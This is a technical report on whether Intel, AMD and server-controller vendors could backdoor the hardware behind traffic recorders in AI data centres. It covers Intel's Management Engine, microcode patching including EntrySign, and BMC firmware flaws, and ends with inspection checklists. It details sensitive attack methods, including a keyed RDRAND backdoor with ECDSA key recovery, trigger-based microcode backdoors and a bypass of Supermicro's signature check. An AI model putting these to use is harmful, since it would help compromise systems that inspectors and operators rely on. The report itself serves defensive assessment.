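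The main restraint on a willing vendor is fear of losing customers. Apple told the New York court that forced assistance could damage its brand. Nvidia has a similar interest in keeping foreign buyers' trust, but its interest in Chinese buyers is shrinking. Faisal reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips in China in its last quarter and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. A company with little left to lose in a foreign market has less reason to resist its own government, although exposure of its cooperation would still frighten customers elsewhere.

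The risk of leaks restrains governments less than it may appear to, because few people need to know. Apple estimated that a new version of a phone's operating system would take six to ten employees, and a small change to a traffic recorder might take fewer. Litigation helps only if the vendor wants to fight. Apple did not object in the 70 or so cases before the New York dispute, and Orenstein ruled on the question only because he invited the company to argue it. If a vendor quietly agreed to its government's request, no judge would have a reason to review it.

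No public court record, leak or company disclosure shows a government forcing a chip maker to sign malicious firmware. The order to Apple came closest, but it concerned phone software, and Apple never built it. In 2015 Kaspersky described spying tools that could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from about a dozen brands. Researchers widely link the tools to the US National Security Agency, but no public evidence shows that the drive makers helped. The lack of a known case is only modestly reassuring, because most of the laws above would make it illegal for the company to reveal one.

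## Judging management engines: the Intel controversy

Critics call Intel's Management Engine a backdoor more often than any other vendor-signed component. It is a separate processor that runs Intel's own code beneath the operating system. Nearly every Intel chipset since 2008 has contained one, and AMD builds a similar processor into its chips, so a traffic recorder built around either company's processors would have one too. Researchers have studied Intel's engine in public since at least 2009, which makes it a good test of how much outsiders can learn about a vendor's firmware.

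### A computer inside the chipset

The engine sits in the chipset, which connects the main processor to the rest of the computer. Intel now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine and describes it in a white paper, *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022). The engine has its own encryption hardware, up to 1,920 kilobytes of private memory and a 32-bit processor based on the 486, a design from 1989. Its operating system derives from MINIX, a small system written for teaching. The engine's firmware shares a flash chip with the BIOS, the main processor's start-up code.

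The main processor cannot start without the engine. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by researchers at the Moscow security company Positive Technologies, traces the start-up of version 11, which Intel introduced in 2015.

1. Code in the engine's ROM checks Intel's signature on the firmware and loads a small module called RBE.
2. RBE checks three more modules (KERNEL, SYSLIB and BUP) and hands control to the kernel.
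3. The kernel starts BUP, short for "bring-up", which sets the computer's clocks, prepares power management and waits for the main processor to start.
4. When the BIOS reports that the main memory is ready, BUP starts the engine's other services.

Only Intel can sign this firmware. Gehler and colleagues explain that Intel keeps the private keys in a secured facility and makes new ones for each major generation. Computer makers deliver the updates to users, so a malicious update would normally pass through a second company. That company could withhold the update, but it would have little chance of recognising it as malicious.

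Experts disagree about how much of a computer the engine can reach. Ermolov and Goryachy's *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer* (2017) describes virtually unlimited access to the computer's data, including network packets and screen images. Skochinsky and Corna, who are independent reverse engineers, describe narrower access in their 2017 talk *Intel ME: Myths and Reality*. They agree that the engine can read and write main memory, but say that the hardware blocks its access to some protected areas and that, as far as they know, the engine needs help from other software to control most devices. Even this narrower access would be enough to falsify a traffic record while it is in memory.

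Critics often confuse the engine with Active Management Technology (AMT), an optional product that runs on it. AMT lets a company's administrators see a computer's screen, control its keyboard and restart it over the network, even when it is switched off, as long as it is plugged in. Intel created the engine in 2005 to run AMT, then gradually added other functions, such as fan control and secure key storage. Consumer computers and servers have the engine but not AMT. Turning AMT off, or buying a machine without it, therefore removes one means of remote access but leaves Intel's signed code running.

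### The dispute from 2009 to 2020

In 2009 Alexander Tereshkin and Rafal Wojtczuk showed they could insert code into a part of main memory that the engine used for storage. Intel responded by encrypting that area and checking its contents. Much of the later criticism was about the engine's secrecy. Hackaday's *Neutralizing Intel's Management Engine* (2016) called the engine the most dangerous computer hardware ever made, because outsiders could not read its code and one successful attack would expose every recent Intel computer.

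The first flaw to alarm the wider public was in AMT. It let an attacker get past AMT's password check, and Intel confirmed it on 1 May 2017 after outside researchers had reported it. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and could give a remote attacker the same powers as a company's administrators, but only on machines where someone had set AMT up. A week later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, pointed out that these powers did not include running code on the engine itself. EFF worried more that other modules might have similar flaws and that owners could not remove those modules.

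EFF asked Intel to document the engine's modules, let customers audit the code, and either provide a supported way to disable the engine or allow a minimal image that outsiders could check. If other security features needed the engine, EFF wanted an image that did only that work. Intel has partly met the demand for documentation with its white paper, first published in 2020. Intel also mentions external audits and independent code reviews in the paper, but the source code remains secret, so customers have to trust the reviewers Intel has given access.

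In August 2017 Positive Technologies found that the engine already had an off switch of sorts. While reading configuration files from Intel's tools for motherboard makers, the researchers noticed a field called "reserve_hap", which a comment expanded to "High Assurance Platform", the name of a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency (NSA). When they set the bit, the engine stopped answering commands. In a statement given to both the researchers and The Register (*Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch*), Intel said it had added the setting at the request of computer makers whose customer was evaluating the programme, had tested it only to a limited extent, and did not officially support it.

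Ermolov and Goryachy, from the same company, announced in December 2017 that they had run unsigned code on the engine. They exploited a flaw in BUP, which processed an unsigned file. The attack needed write access to the engine's part of the flash chip, which many computer makers had failed to lock, and it gave the researchers debugging access to the engine's processor. Intel had known about the flaw since 27 June and published its advisory on 20 November. Installing the corrected firmware was only a partial fix, because the engine's ROM did not check version numbers and would still accept the old, vulnerable image. According to Gehler and colleagues, Intel introduced fuse-based rollback protection with version 12, and computer makers decide whether to enable it.

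SecurityWeek reported in March 2020 that most Intel chipsets of the previous five years had a flaw in the engine's ROM, where no update can correct it. Intel had learned of it from a partner and issued an advisory in May 2019, and Positive Technologies later discovered it independently. Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* warned that a local attacker could extract a secret key from the chipset, decrypt data and forge the engine's attestation, and that nobody could detect the key's theft.

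As a second layer of protection, Intel encrypts the chipset key with another key that all chips of a generation share. Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* describes how researchers extracted this shared key on two families of low-power Intel processors, Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake, which they needed to do only once per family. Newer chips have the same design weakness, although an attacker would first need a way to run code on their engines. For an inspecting state, the damage includes false attestation reports as well as stolen data, because anyone who holds a chip's keys can impersonate it.

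### What HAP and me_cleaner turn off

The HAP bit takes effect late in the start-up. BUP prepares the hardware as usual, but then waits in a loop until the computer restarts or shuts down, instead of starting the engine's other services. Positive Technologies concluded that the engine cannot leave this mode by itself, because the researchers found no code in the modules they read that would allow it. They could not read the ROM at the time, so they relied on a similar module in pre-release firmware.

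Corna's tool me_cleaner instead erases most of the engine's firmware from the flash chip. This is possible because Intel signs each firmware partition separately and does not sign the table that lists them. Without valid firmware, many computers switch themselves off after 30 minutes, so Corna removed pieces one at a time until only the essential modules were left. On versions 6 to 10, the tool reduces as much as 5 MiB of firmware to 84 KiB, and on version 11, as much as 6.6 MiB to 330 KiB.

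| Method | What stops | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| HAP bit, version 11 | The services that BUP would normally start, including AMT | ROM, RBE, KERNEL, SYSLIB and BUP |
| me_cleaner, versions 6 to 10 | All modules except BUP and its configuration module, ROMP | ROM and BUP |
| me_cleaner, version 11 | All modules except the four needed for start-up | ROM, RBE, KERNEL, SYSLIB and BUP |
| "Soft" disabling | Normal operation, after the BIOS sends the engine a disable command | Start-up code, including the code that carries out the command |

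In December 2017, firmware developers argued on the mailing list of coreboot, an open-source BIOS replacement, about whether this counts as "disabled". Pearson (2017), of the hardware company Raptor Engineering, objected to the word because the kernel and other start-up code still run. Others replied that an engine that no longer answers commands is disabled for practical purposes. Pearson's objection matters more for security because both methods leave BUP in place. Ermolov and Goryachy had attacked BUP, so neither method would have stopped them.

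Owners also lose some features, including AMT, overclocking, some copy protection and the engine's built-in security module, according to Skochinsky and Corna. Some computers no longer start, according to *me_cleaner*'s documentation. Results from laptops may not apply to AI servers. On version 11, removing modules can by itself put the engine into a disabled state, but Positive Technologies found that this does not happen with the server firmware.

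HAP mode's most serious conflict may be with Boot Guard, Intel's secure boot for the BIOS, which the engine helps set up and which checks the computer maker's signature. Positive Technologies found that HAP mode changes an extra bit in Boot Guard's settings, but could not work out what the bit does. One participant in *Intel ME Neuter vs. HAP Bit Switch vs. RISC-V vs. ARM (Rockchip)*, a discussion on the forum of the security-focused operating system Qubes OS, reports that the firmware project Dasharo and the laptop maker NovaCustom found that Boot Guard fails under HAP but works with soft disabling. This report is second-hand, so an assessor should test it on the actual machine. If the report is true, an owner who sets the HAP bit disables most of Intel's code in the engine but makes it easier for someone else to replace the BIOS.

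### Testing the backdoor claim

Intel's management engine is a backdoor if the word means a powerful component that only its vendor can reprogram, and Intel's own white paper describes it. The more serious accusation is that Intel or the NSA has already hidden a means of access in the engine. A Chinese industry association made a similar claim in 2024. Intel has repeatedly denied designing backdoors into its products, and says its products don't give it access to a computer without the owner's explicit permission.

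The engine could certainly support such access. It can read and alter most of the main memory, imitate a disk or USB device, and on some machines use the network while the main processor is off. Intel once sold a remote shutdown function as part of an anti-theft service, available in versions 4.1 to 9. Skochinsky and Corna describe how the service could lock a stolen laptop when it received a "poison pill" over a mobile network. The engine acted on the command only if Intel had signed it and the owner had subscribed. Intel closed the service in 2015 and removed the code from version 10. The function was public and optional, but it shows that a short message signed by the vendor could disable a computer remotely.

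Reverse engineers have found many flaws and one undocumented switch, but they have not published evidence of a hidden access function. Positive Technologies had little obvious reason to protect the NSA, and it published despite Intel's bounty for the BUP flaw. The closest it came to finding such a function was a debugging module that Intel does not include in ordinary firmware. When this module runs, the ROM leaves the chip's root keys accessible, which the researchers call "a real backdoor" because Intel engineers could use it to decrypt a customer's data. Gehler and colleagues confirm that the ROM will load such a module if it finds one in the flash chip with a valid Intel signature. But Positive Technologies never saw the module, and debugging is a plausible reason for it to exist. The finding shows that Intel could gain this access on these chips, but it is not evidence that Intel has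 done so.

Skochinsky thinks an NSA backdoor "pretty unlikely", and asks why a government that controlled Intel would request the HAP bit. But an agency that knew of a backdoor would want to switch off the engine on its own computers, as would an agency that only feared unknown flaws, so the HAP bit is about equally consistent with both. According to the Qubes OS forum participant, the developers at Dasharo and NovaCustom, who have worked closely with the engine, have not reported a backdoor. Their experience is useful evidence about the engine's normal behaviour, but a function that waits for a secret trigger would not be visible in normal use.

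Secret source code is less of an obstacle than critics often assume. Skochinsky and Corna argue that it is better to examine the compiled code, because that is what the hardware runs, and note that researchers found the publicly known flaws without the source. The main obstacle is time. Intel compressed version 11 of the firmware using unpublished tables, which Positive Technologies had to reconstruct before it could read anything. Even then, the researchers found the HAP bit only because Intel had labelled it in a configuration file. An unlabelled bit with the same effect could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

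A search also covers only the version the researchers examined. Intel could sign another the next day, and every engine of that generation would accept it, so inspectors would have to compare each new version with the last and examine every change.

Ordinary flaws also make management engines harder to judge, because a deliberate flaw can look like an honest mistake. Intel's *IPAS* (2020) reports that the company itself found 87% of the engine flaws it addressed in 2019. This suggests that Intel takes finding them seriously, but it also means that Intel usually knows about a flaw before its customers do, and the US government could ask for the details in the meantime.

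### AMD's processor and the position in 2026

AMD's equivalent is the Platform Security Processor, now officially part of AMD Secure Technology. It is a small Arm processor inside the same package as the main one, and AMD has included it in almost all its processors since 2013. It runs AMD-signed firmware before the main processor starts. On server chips it also manages the keys that encrypt virtual machines' memory, so anyone who controls it could undermine a protection that customers use against a data centre's operator.

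After Intel's 2017 flaws, some motherboard makers added a BIOS option to disable AMD's security processor. Pearson considers the word "disable" as misleading here as it is for Intel, because the computer still needs the security processor to start and the option can only limit it. AMD's firmware has had serious flaws too. In 2021 Robert Buhren and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin disturbed the supply voltage of AMD server chips and ran their own code on the security processor. They needed physical access, which a host state would have. An assessor therefore gains little by choosing AMD over Intel for this reason alone, especially as both vendors are subject to US law.

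Both engines are still standard in new processors in 2026, and the tools for limiting Intel's have aged. In the discussion *A simple question about the me_cleaner* (2025), the developer Daniel Maslowski noted that nobody had updated the original tool for seven years and it supports only older chipsets. According to the forum thread *Any use of ME-Cleaner on i9 14th gen CPUs*, owners of recent Intel machines can at most set the HAP bit. Some vendors make this easy. Nitrokey's *Disabling Intel Management Engine* describes a BIOS menu that offers both HAP and soft disabling, and Dasharo has test procedures for both modes on processors from Alder Lake (2021) onwards.

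The published reverse engineering is also ageing. Most of it concerns version 11 and other chips from the second half of the 2010s, whereas a computer that the firmware company 3mdeb tested in November 2025 ran version 18. According to Gehler and colleagues, BUP lost its access to the engine's main keys in version 12, and later versions added hardware defences against the kind of attack that Ermolov and Goryachy used. These changes probably make it harder for outsiders to break in, but they do not restrain Intel, and they may make it harder for independent researchers to examine the engine.

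### Checking a particular machine

An assessor who has access to a machine can still rule out many ordinary problems. The checks below start with the easiest.

1. **Version and locks.** Record the engine's exact firmware version and look it up in Intel's security advisories. Free software can report whether the factory settings are locked and debugging is off. 3mdeb's *The Dasharo Path to HSI-3* (2025) shows such a report, which lists engine version 18.0.10.2285 as valid, manufacturing mode as locked and Boot Guard as enabled. Some of these answers come from the engine itself, so they are better at revealing mistakes than deception.
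2. **AMT.** Check the BIOS settings, then test from another computer whether the machine answers on network ports 16992 and 16993, which AMT uses. A negative result does not cover the past, because, as EFF warned, an attacker may have switched AMT off after using it.
3. **Boot Guard.** According to 3mdeb's *Introduction to deguard* (2025), any value other than zero in the processor's register 0x13A means that Boot Guard is on. The assessor also needs to know which policy the maker chose. The slides *Intel BootGuard* list several, and one of them records a failed check but lets the computer start anyway. On Intel's Skylake and Kaby Lake processors, from 2015 and 2016, a passing result deserves less trust, because coreboot's *Intel BootGuard bypass on Skylake/Kabylake* documents a way around the check.
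4. **HAP.** Read the bit directly from the flash chip with an external programmer, a device that connects to the chip's pins. The absence of the engine from the operating system's list of devices proves little, since the BIOS can hide it.
5. **The firmware image.** Use the same programmer to copy the whole flash chip, and compare the engine's code with a reference copy of that version. The data areas will differ from machine to machine. Keep the copy in case a later update overwrites the code. This check cannot reach the ROM or the fuses.
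6. **Measurements.** Recent engines hash their own firmware and pass the results to the BIOS, which records them in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs attestation reports. Find out whether the TPM is a separate chip. Intel also offers one that runs on the engine, and in that case the assessor would be relying on the engine to vouch for itself.
7. **Network traffic.** Record everything the machine sends, using separate equipment, because the engine can send packets that the main operating system never sees. Include periods when the computer is switched off but plugged in. Silence over several weeks makes routine spying less likely, but a dormant function could still be waiting for a signal.

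The assessor should repeat the version, HAP and image checks after every update. Skochinsky and Corna warn that some computers automatically undo me_cleaner's changes, so an engine that the owner has limited may later run in full again.

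## Judging microcode updates

Microcode runs inside the main processor rather than in a separate one like a management engine, so a vendor that changes it can falsify a result as the processor calculates it. Intel has been able to patch its processors' microcode since 1995 and AMD since 1999. Assessors have less evidence about microcode than about management engines, because the updates are usually encrypted and outsiders have read the microcode of only a few chips.

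### How a patch overrides the built-in version

A processor breaks each program instruction into simpler steps called micro-operations. Fixed circuits translate the common instructions. For complex ones, the processor looks up a short program in a ROM on the chip and carries out its steps. There can be more than 50 of them, according to *CustomProcessingUnit* (Borrello, Easdon and colleagues, 2023). Complex instructions include those that report the processor's model, change its internal settings or return a random number.

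Koppe, Kollenda and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode*, explain how a patch overrides the fixed programs in this ROM. The processor has a small writable memory, called patch RAM, and a few match registers, each holding one ROM address. When the processor reaches one of those addresses, it continues in patch RAM instead. The patch can replace the whole instruction or do something extra and jump back into the ROM.

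Patch RAM loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer must reload the patch at every start. The BIOS usually does this, and the operating system can load a newer patch afterwards. Borrello and colleagues traced the loading process on Goldmont, a low-power Intel design.

1. Software gives the processor the memory address of the update file. The processor copies the file into a protected area that ordinary programs cannot read.
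2. It checks that the file is meant for this processor model, and that its security version is not lower than that of the patch already loaded.
3. It hashes the public key in the file and compares the result with a built-in value.
4. It derives a decryption key from a built-in secret and a number in the file, and decrypts the patch.
5. It hashes the decrypted patch and verifies Intel's signature.
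6. It carries out the commands in the patch, which fill the patch RAM and the match registers.

The version check in step 2 is weaker than a minimum version fused into the processor. No patch is loaded immediately after power-on, so this check alone would not stop someone from starting the computer with an older signed version. The commands in step 6 can also vary with the processor's state, so one file could in principle make different changes on different machines, which would suit a targeted update.

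### What the owner can see

The owner receives a signed file and can learn only a little from it.

| Evidence | What it tells the owner | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Header of an Intel file | Version, release date and intended processor model | Which instructions the patch changes |
| Hash of the file | Whether other customers have the same file | Whether that shared file is harmless |
| Version number reported by the processor | Which patch is probably loaded | Whether the patch has falsified the number |

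On Goldmont, Intel's signature covers the decrypted contents of the update file, so owners cannot independently check the signature unless they can decrypt the file. Companies that distribute the files know little more. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-36347* admits that the company has "very limited to no visibility and control" over vendors' binary files, which it mostly passes on to its customers.

Comparing hashes is the most useful check. Borrello and colleagues mention a public collection of 453 Intel production patches, and a file that appeared on one site but in no collection would need explaining. The owner should also extract the copy inside the BIOS image, because the computer loads that one first.

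### Unsigned patches on older AMD chips

Koppe and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum first presented their work in 2017. They chose AMD's K8 and K10 processors, sold from 2003 to 2013, because these chips did not check signatures on microcode patches. AMD had only scrambled the patch files and added a checksum.

The researchers still had to learn an undocumented language. They wrote a minimal operating system and connected three test computers to small controllers that could restart them after a crash. They redirected one ROM address at a time to a patch that always crashed, which showed them which addresses belonged to which instruction. Then they changed individual bits and watched the effect on the processor. They also ground down a chip layer by layer and photographed its ROM with an electron microscope. Their tools could interpret about 40% of the micro-operations in AMD's own patches.

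This was enough to build working backdoors. One patch changed the division instruction so that when the two numbers had particular values, the processor skipped a byte of the program and ran code hidden inside what looked like ordinary data. Otherwise, division worked normally. The researchers triggered this backdoor from a web page in Firefox. Another patch made a shift instruction give a wrong answer or run slowly for chosen inputs, which can help an attacker work out a private key from otherwise sound encryption software. Tests of normal behaviour would almost certainly miss such triggers, because two specific 32-bit values occur together by chance only about once in 2^64 random trials.

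A follow-up study, *An Exploratory Analysis of Microcode as a Building Block for System Defenses* (2020), recovered more of the K8's ROM and used patches to add protections, including a secure update mechanism written in microcode.

### Reading Intel's Goldmont microcode

Intel's microcode updates were signed, so Ermolov and colleagues reached the microcode through a since-corrected flaw in the management engine. The flaw let them switch Goldmont chips into a debugging mode that Intel reserves for itself. They copied out the microcode and found two undocumented instructions that can read and write the processor's internal memories in this mode.

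Borrello and colleagues built on this work with a tool that translates the microcode into readable form and installs custom patches. As a test on an Intel Celeron N3350, they changed the random-number instruction so that it always returned the text "Hello World!". They also did the first public security review of the update process and found only a minor weakness, which they could not exploit. This is reassuring about attacks by outsiders, at least on this chip, but it does not rule out a malicious update from Intel itself.

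*Analyzing and Exploiting Branch Mispredictions in Microcode* (2025) identifies Goldmont as the only Intel design known to have publicly available microcode as of January 2025. The paper infers that Intel's later low-power cores are similar to Goldmont, because one complex instruction takes 18 or 19 micro-operations on all four generations compared. The same instruction takes 10 or 11 on the performance cores found in most Intel servers, so an assessor cannot assume that the Goldmont findings apply to an AI server.

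### EntrySign

AMD's newer Zen processors check signatures, but Rizzo, Janke and colleagues at Google found a way to make them accept patches that didn't come from AMD. They named the flaw EntrySign, and Google reported it to AMD in September 2024.

AMD mistakenly used CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a hash function to shorten data before checking a signature. A hash function has no secret and must prevent anyone from constructing a different message with the same output. A message authentication code lets two parties who share a secret key detect changes by outsiders, but it does not have to resist someone who knows the key. That person can construct a different message with the same code. Here the message could be a public key or a patch, so the processor would match a forged patch to a signature that AMD had made for a genuine one.

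Every Zen processor needs the same CMAC key to check microcode updates, so extracting it from one chip endangers them all. Google's researchers recognised the key from an old Zen 1 chip as an example printed in a NIST standard, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. In *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) argues that any fixed key would eventually have leaked and allowed the same attack, so the choice of key was not the real mistake.

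Google announced in February 2025 that Zen 1 to Zen 4 were vulnerable, and AMD added Zen 5 to its bulletin in April. An attacker needs administrator access to the machine itself, outside any virtual machine, which the operator of a data centre has but most criminals on the internet don't.

AMD's fix replaces CMAC with a secure hash function. The faulty check is in ROM, so the computer has to install the corrected version every time it starts, before anyone can load a forged patch. AMD's security processor does this, which is why owners need a new BIOS. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone cannot fully solve the problem.

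The fix also shows that a signed patch can change how the processor checks later patches. A vendor could misuse this by signing one patch that weakens the check, which would let an intelligence agency load its own unsigned microcode until the next restart.

Linux developers added a second barrier. According to Ubuntu's list of changes, Linux now loads only AMD patches whose SHA-256 hashes it recognises. It would reject a validly signed patch that AMD had made for a single customer. But the barrier does not cover microcode that the BIOS loads.

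EntrySign mattered most for confidential computing, which encrypts memory to protect customers' virtual machines from the data centre's operator. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, also gives the customer an attestation report. Forged microcode could have let the operator read or alter the protected data. AMD told customers to check their reports for the version numbers that confirm the fix.

That check is no longer reliable on EPYC Milan, the first server generation with SEV-SNP. Using only software, Shen and Qin (2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*) extracted the secret from which a Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with this secret can forge a report for any firmware version, so an operator could leave EntrySign unpatched and still send customers a report that lists a patched version.

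For a while, the EntrySign vulnerability let outsiders change AMD microcode, as AMD itself always can. Cryptographic protections normally "prevent all but Intel and AMD" from doing so, according to the researchers' summary reproduced in Thinkst's *EntrySign*. The fix stopped outsiders from changing microcode on updated machines, but AMD still can.

Machines without the fix remain useful for research. *The Angry Path to Zen* (Kollenda, 2025) presents tools for writing and testing microcode on Zen 1 to Zen 5. Kollenda's team also read a Zen 1 chip's ROM with an electron microscope and could follow the routine that decrypts updates. They still do not understand much of what they found, so inspectors could not yet use this work to approve a patch, but it is a starting point for reading one.

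### A predictable random-number instruction

Suppose a traffic recorder with an ordinary Intel or AMD processor creates its signing key from four calls to RDRAND, the processor's random-number instruction, which returns 64 bits each time. An attacker would normally have to guess among 2^256 possible keys.

Google's demonstration patch for EntrySign made RDRAND always return 4. Solar Designer relays that the researchers also made RDRAND mark the value as invalid, so that properly written software would reject it. A malicious vendor would want numbers that look random, so its patch could calculate the *i*-th output as F(*K*, *x*, *i*), where F is a keyed function, *K* is a secret that only the vendor knows, and *x* is a 32-bit number that differs between devices. If F were well designed, statistical tests run without *K* would find nothing wrong.

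The vendor would have to try only 2^32 values of *x*, or about 4.3 billion. For each, it would calculate the resulting signing key and check whether its public key matches the recorder's. At 100,000 attempts a second, this would take less than 12 hours. The vendor could then sign false traffic records that inspectors could not tell from genuine ones. Restarting the recorder without the patch would not help, because the weak key would remain in use until someone replaced it.

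A patch installed after the recorder has created a good key could still expose it. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, every signature requires a new secret number *k*. If *h* is the hash of the signed message, *r* and *s* are the two halves of the signature, and *n* is a public constant, then the private key is

*d* = (*s* · *k* − *h*) · *r*^−1 mod *n*.

Anyone who has the message and its signature knows everything on the right except *k*. If *k* comes directly from the altered RDRAND, one signature is enough to reveal the private key.

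Designers can make this attack harder. The recorder could calculate *k* from the private key and the message, which some versions of ECDSA already do. It could also combine RDRAND's output with random numbers from a separate chip made by a company in another country, so that an attacker would have to predict both sources. The safest option is to create and keep the key on that separate chip, because a patch might also interfere with the step that combines the numbers.

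A flaw that weakens random numbers can also look like an honest mistake. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists a flaw in which incomplete cleanup after loading a patch could let a privileged attacker make RDRAND's output less random. The flaw is rated low in severity, and nothing in the entry suggests it was deliberate.

### What limits a malicious patch

Microcode patches have little space on the chips researchers have studied. Goldmont's patch RAM holds 384 micro-operations, about 1.6% of what fits in its ROM, and the processor can redirect at most 64 addresses. The old AMD chips had only eight match registers, and Koppe and colleagues could intercept only complex instructions on them. A patch of this size could check for one value and change one result, but it could not contain a long list of targets or analyse network traffic. Keys are therefore a more likely target than the traffic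 records themselves. The RDRAND attack might well fit, since Borrello and colleagues wrote a simple keyed function in 54 micro-operations. Vendors keep these details secret, so current server chips may have more room.

**Reloading.** A patch that must survive a restart needs a copy in the BIOS or on disk, where inspectors can find it and compare it with the published file. A host that cooperates with the vendor can avoid leaving this evidence by loading the patch from a portable drive, letting the recorder create a weak key, and then switching off the power to erase the patch.

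**The operator's consent.** A vendor normally cannot patch a processor on its own, because someone has to install a new BIOS or operating-system file. China could therefore refuse microcode updates for recorders in its own data centres, but known flaws would stay unpatched. In November 2026, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported more than 200 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD products, though many were not in microcode.

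Refusing one update can also block later ones. According to Ubuntu, AMD machines without the EntrySign BIOS fix cannot use newer microcode, and updated versions of Linux keep them on the last compatible release, from October 2025. An operator who refuses the BIOS update therefore also misses every microcode fix released since then.

The operator of the American data centre may want the malicious patch installed, so Chinese inspectors there would need their own copy of every microcode file. They would also need a way to confirm which file the processor had loaded without relying on what the processor itself reports.

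## Judging the remote-management controllers in AI servers

A malicious microcode patch is lost when a server restarts unless a copy is stored, and the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can write that copy into the BIOS over the network. The BMC is a small computer on the server's board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. It also collects power, temperature and inventory readings that inspectors might want to use as evidence. An assessor needs to know who can change the BMC's code and how far to trust its readings.

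### A second computer on the board

As Moore explains in *Lights Out* (2026), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, a BMC has its own processor, memory, flash chip and user accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. It starts as soon as someone plugs the server in, before any of the server's own firmware, and keeps running until someone cuts the mains power, even if the server is shut down.

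Administrators use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to turn the server on and off, see its screen, type on its keyboard and replace its start-up firmware. They can also have the BMC imitate a USB disk and start the server from whatever the BMC supplies. On Dell servers, the start-up firmware runs code from these virtual drives before the operating system loads. HPE's older iLO 4 controller can read and write a 16 MB window of the server's main memory, and the operating system cannot detect this access. In 2019 researchers used this window to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked.

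A management bus connects the BMC to the power supplies, network cards and GPUs. The BMC reads sensors over this bus and can deliver firmware updates to some of these parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists the BMC among an attacker's routes to a GPU's settings, although the GPU still checks NVIDIA's signature on its main firmware.

AI data centres would struggle to do without remote management. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, notes that they use BMCs to monitor GPU temperatures and power and to manage work across thousands of servers. A training run can last for weeks, and technicians cannot walk to a rack every time a server hangs.

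### Who writes the code and who signs it

Several companies contribute to one BMC, often from different states.

| Layer | Example | State | Influence on the code that runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | ASPEED | Taiwan | Sets the start-up ROM and the hardware links to the server |
| Base firmware | AMI's MegaRAC | United States | Supplies source code to many server makers |
| Finished firmware | Supermicro, Gigabyte, Lenovo | United States, Taiwan, China | Adapts the base code and usually signs the result |
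| Installation | Data-centre operator | Host state | Chooses which signed version to install, and when |

The chip maker's choices can undermine everyone else's. ASPEED shipped two generations of BMC chips with hardware links that let software on the server read and write all of the BMC's memory. The server maker's firmware could switch these links off, but Moore notes that affected products remained on sale for years after researchers disclosed the problem in January 2019.

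AMI has a different kind of influence because it supplies base code to server makers. Eclypsium names Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro among the companies whose servers use AMI's MegaRAC. When AMI fixed a serious flaw on 11 March 2025, HPE and Lenovo issued their own updates for affected products, according to the security company Greenbone. A malicious change could spread the same way. If the US government persuaded AMI to hide one in the base code, a Chinese or Taiwanese server maker might build it into its own firmware and sign it in good faith, so AMI would not need the maker's signing key. AMI would have less control over where the code went, so it would need to include a condition that activated the code only on chosen machines.

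An assessor should therefore ask who supplies each layer and who holds each key that the BMC accepts, because the server's brand gives only part of this information.

### Taking control without a password

AMI's 2025 flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. Redfish, the web interface that administrators use to manage servers, also accepts requests from the server the BMC belongs to. MegaRAC's check for whether a request came from that server relied partly on a text field that the sender could fill in freely. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0 and that the attack worked both over the network and from the server itself.

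The attacker gained full administrator rights. According to Eclypsium, an attacker with these rights could, among other things, alter firmware, force endless restarts or send voltage commands that permanently damage the hardware. For a host state that fears sabotage in a crisis, the restarts and hardware damage matter as much as spying.

CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw on the list. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* gives 25 June 2025 as the date it was added and 16 July as the deadline for US federal agencies to act. The listing does not identify the attackers or the victims.

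An intruder could exploit this flaw to log in without AMI's or a server maker's signing key. To permanently install altered code on a BMC that checks signatures properly, the intruder must also find a second flaw or use an unsigned setting.

In August 2026 Moore announced 123 confirmed flaws in management devices from 31 vendors, 23 of them rated critical or high. Most require a valid login, but on three vendors' software an attacker could become administrator without one. Moore also scanned about 130,000 devices inside company networks, nearly all of them BMCs. Previously known flaws let an attacker into 8.3% of them without a password, and the new findings raised this to 29.2%. The devices belonged to customers of Moore's company, runZero, so the figures may not represent AI data centres. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports, though, that some affected devices controlled a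 million dollars' worth of GPU hardware.

runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a separate flaw from 2026, with a severity score of 9.8, that let anyone who could reach the controller over the network change an administrator's password.

### Altered code with a genuine signature

Flaws in Supermicro's update check are more troubling for inspectors because they let altered code pass as signed. NVIDIA's security researchers found the first, which Supermicro disclosed in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) explains how the check worked.

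A firmware image consists of regions *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, such as the bootloader (the first code to run) and the kernel (the core of the operating system). Supermicro signed the hash of these regions joined in order, H(*R*₁ ‖ *R*₂ ‖ … ‖ *R*ₙ). To verify a new image, the BMC read each region's position and size from a table, hashed the regions in order, and checked the result against Supermicro's signature.

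The table was part of the uploaded image, so the attacker could edit it. The attacker copied the original kernel code into unused space, changed the table to point to the copy, and put malicious code in the original position. The BMC hashed the untouched copy and accepted the signature, but after a restart it ran the malicious code. The table was itself in a signed region, but the attacker could keep an untouched copy of that region too.

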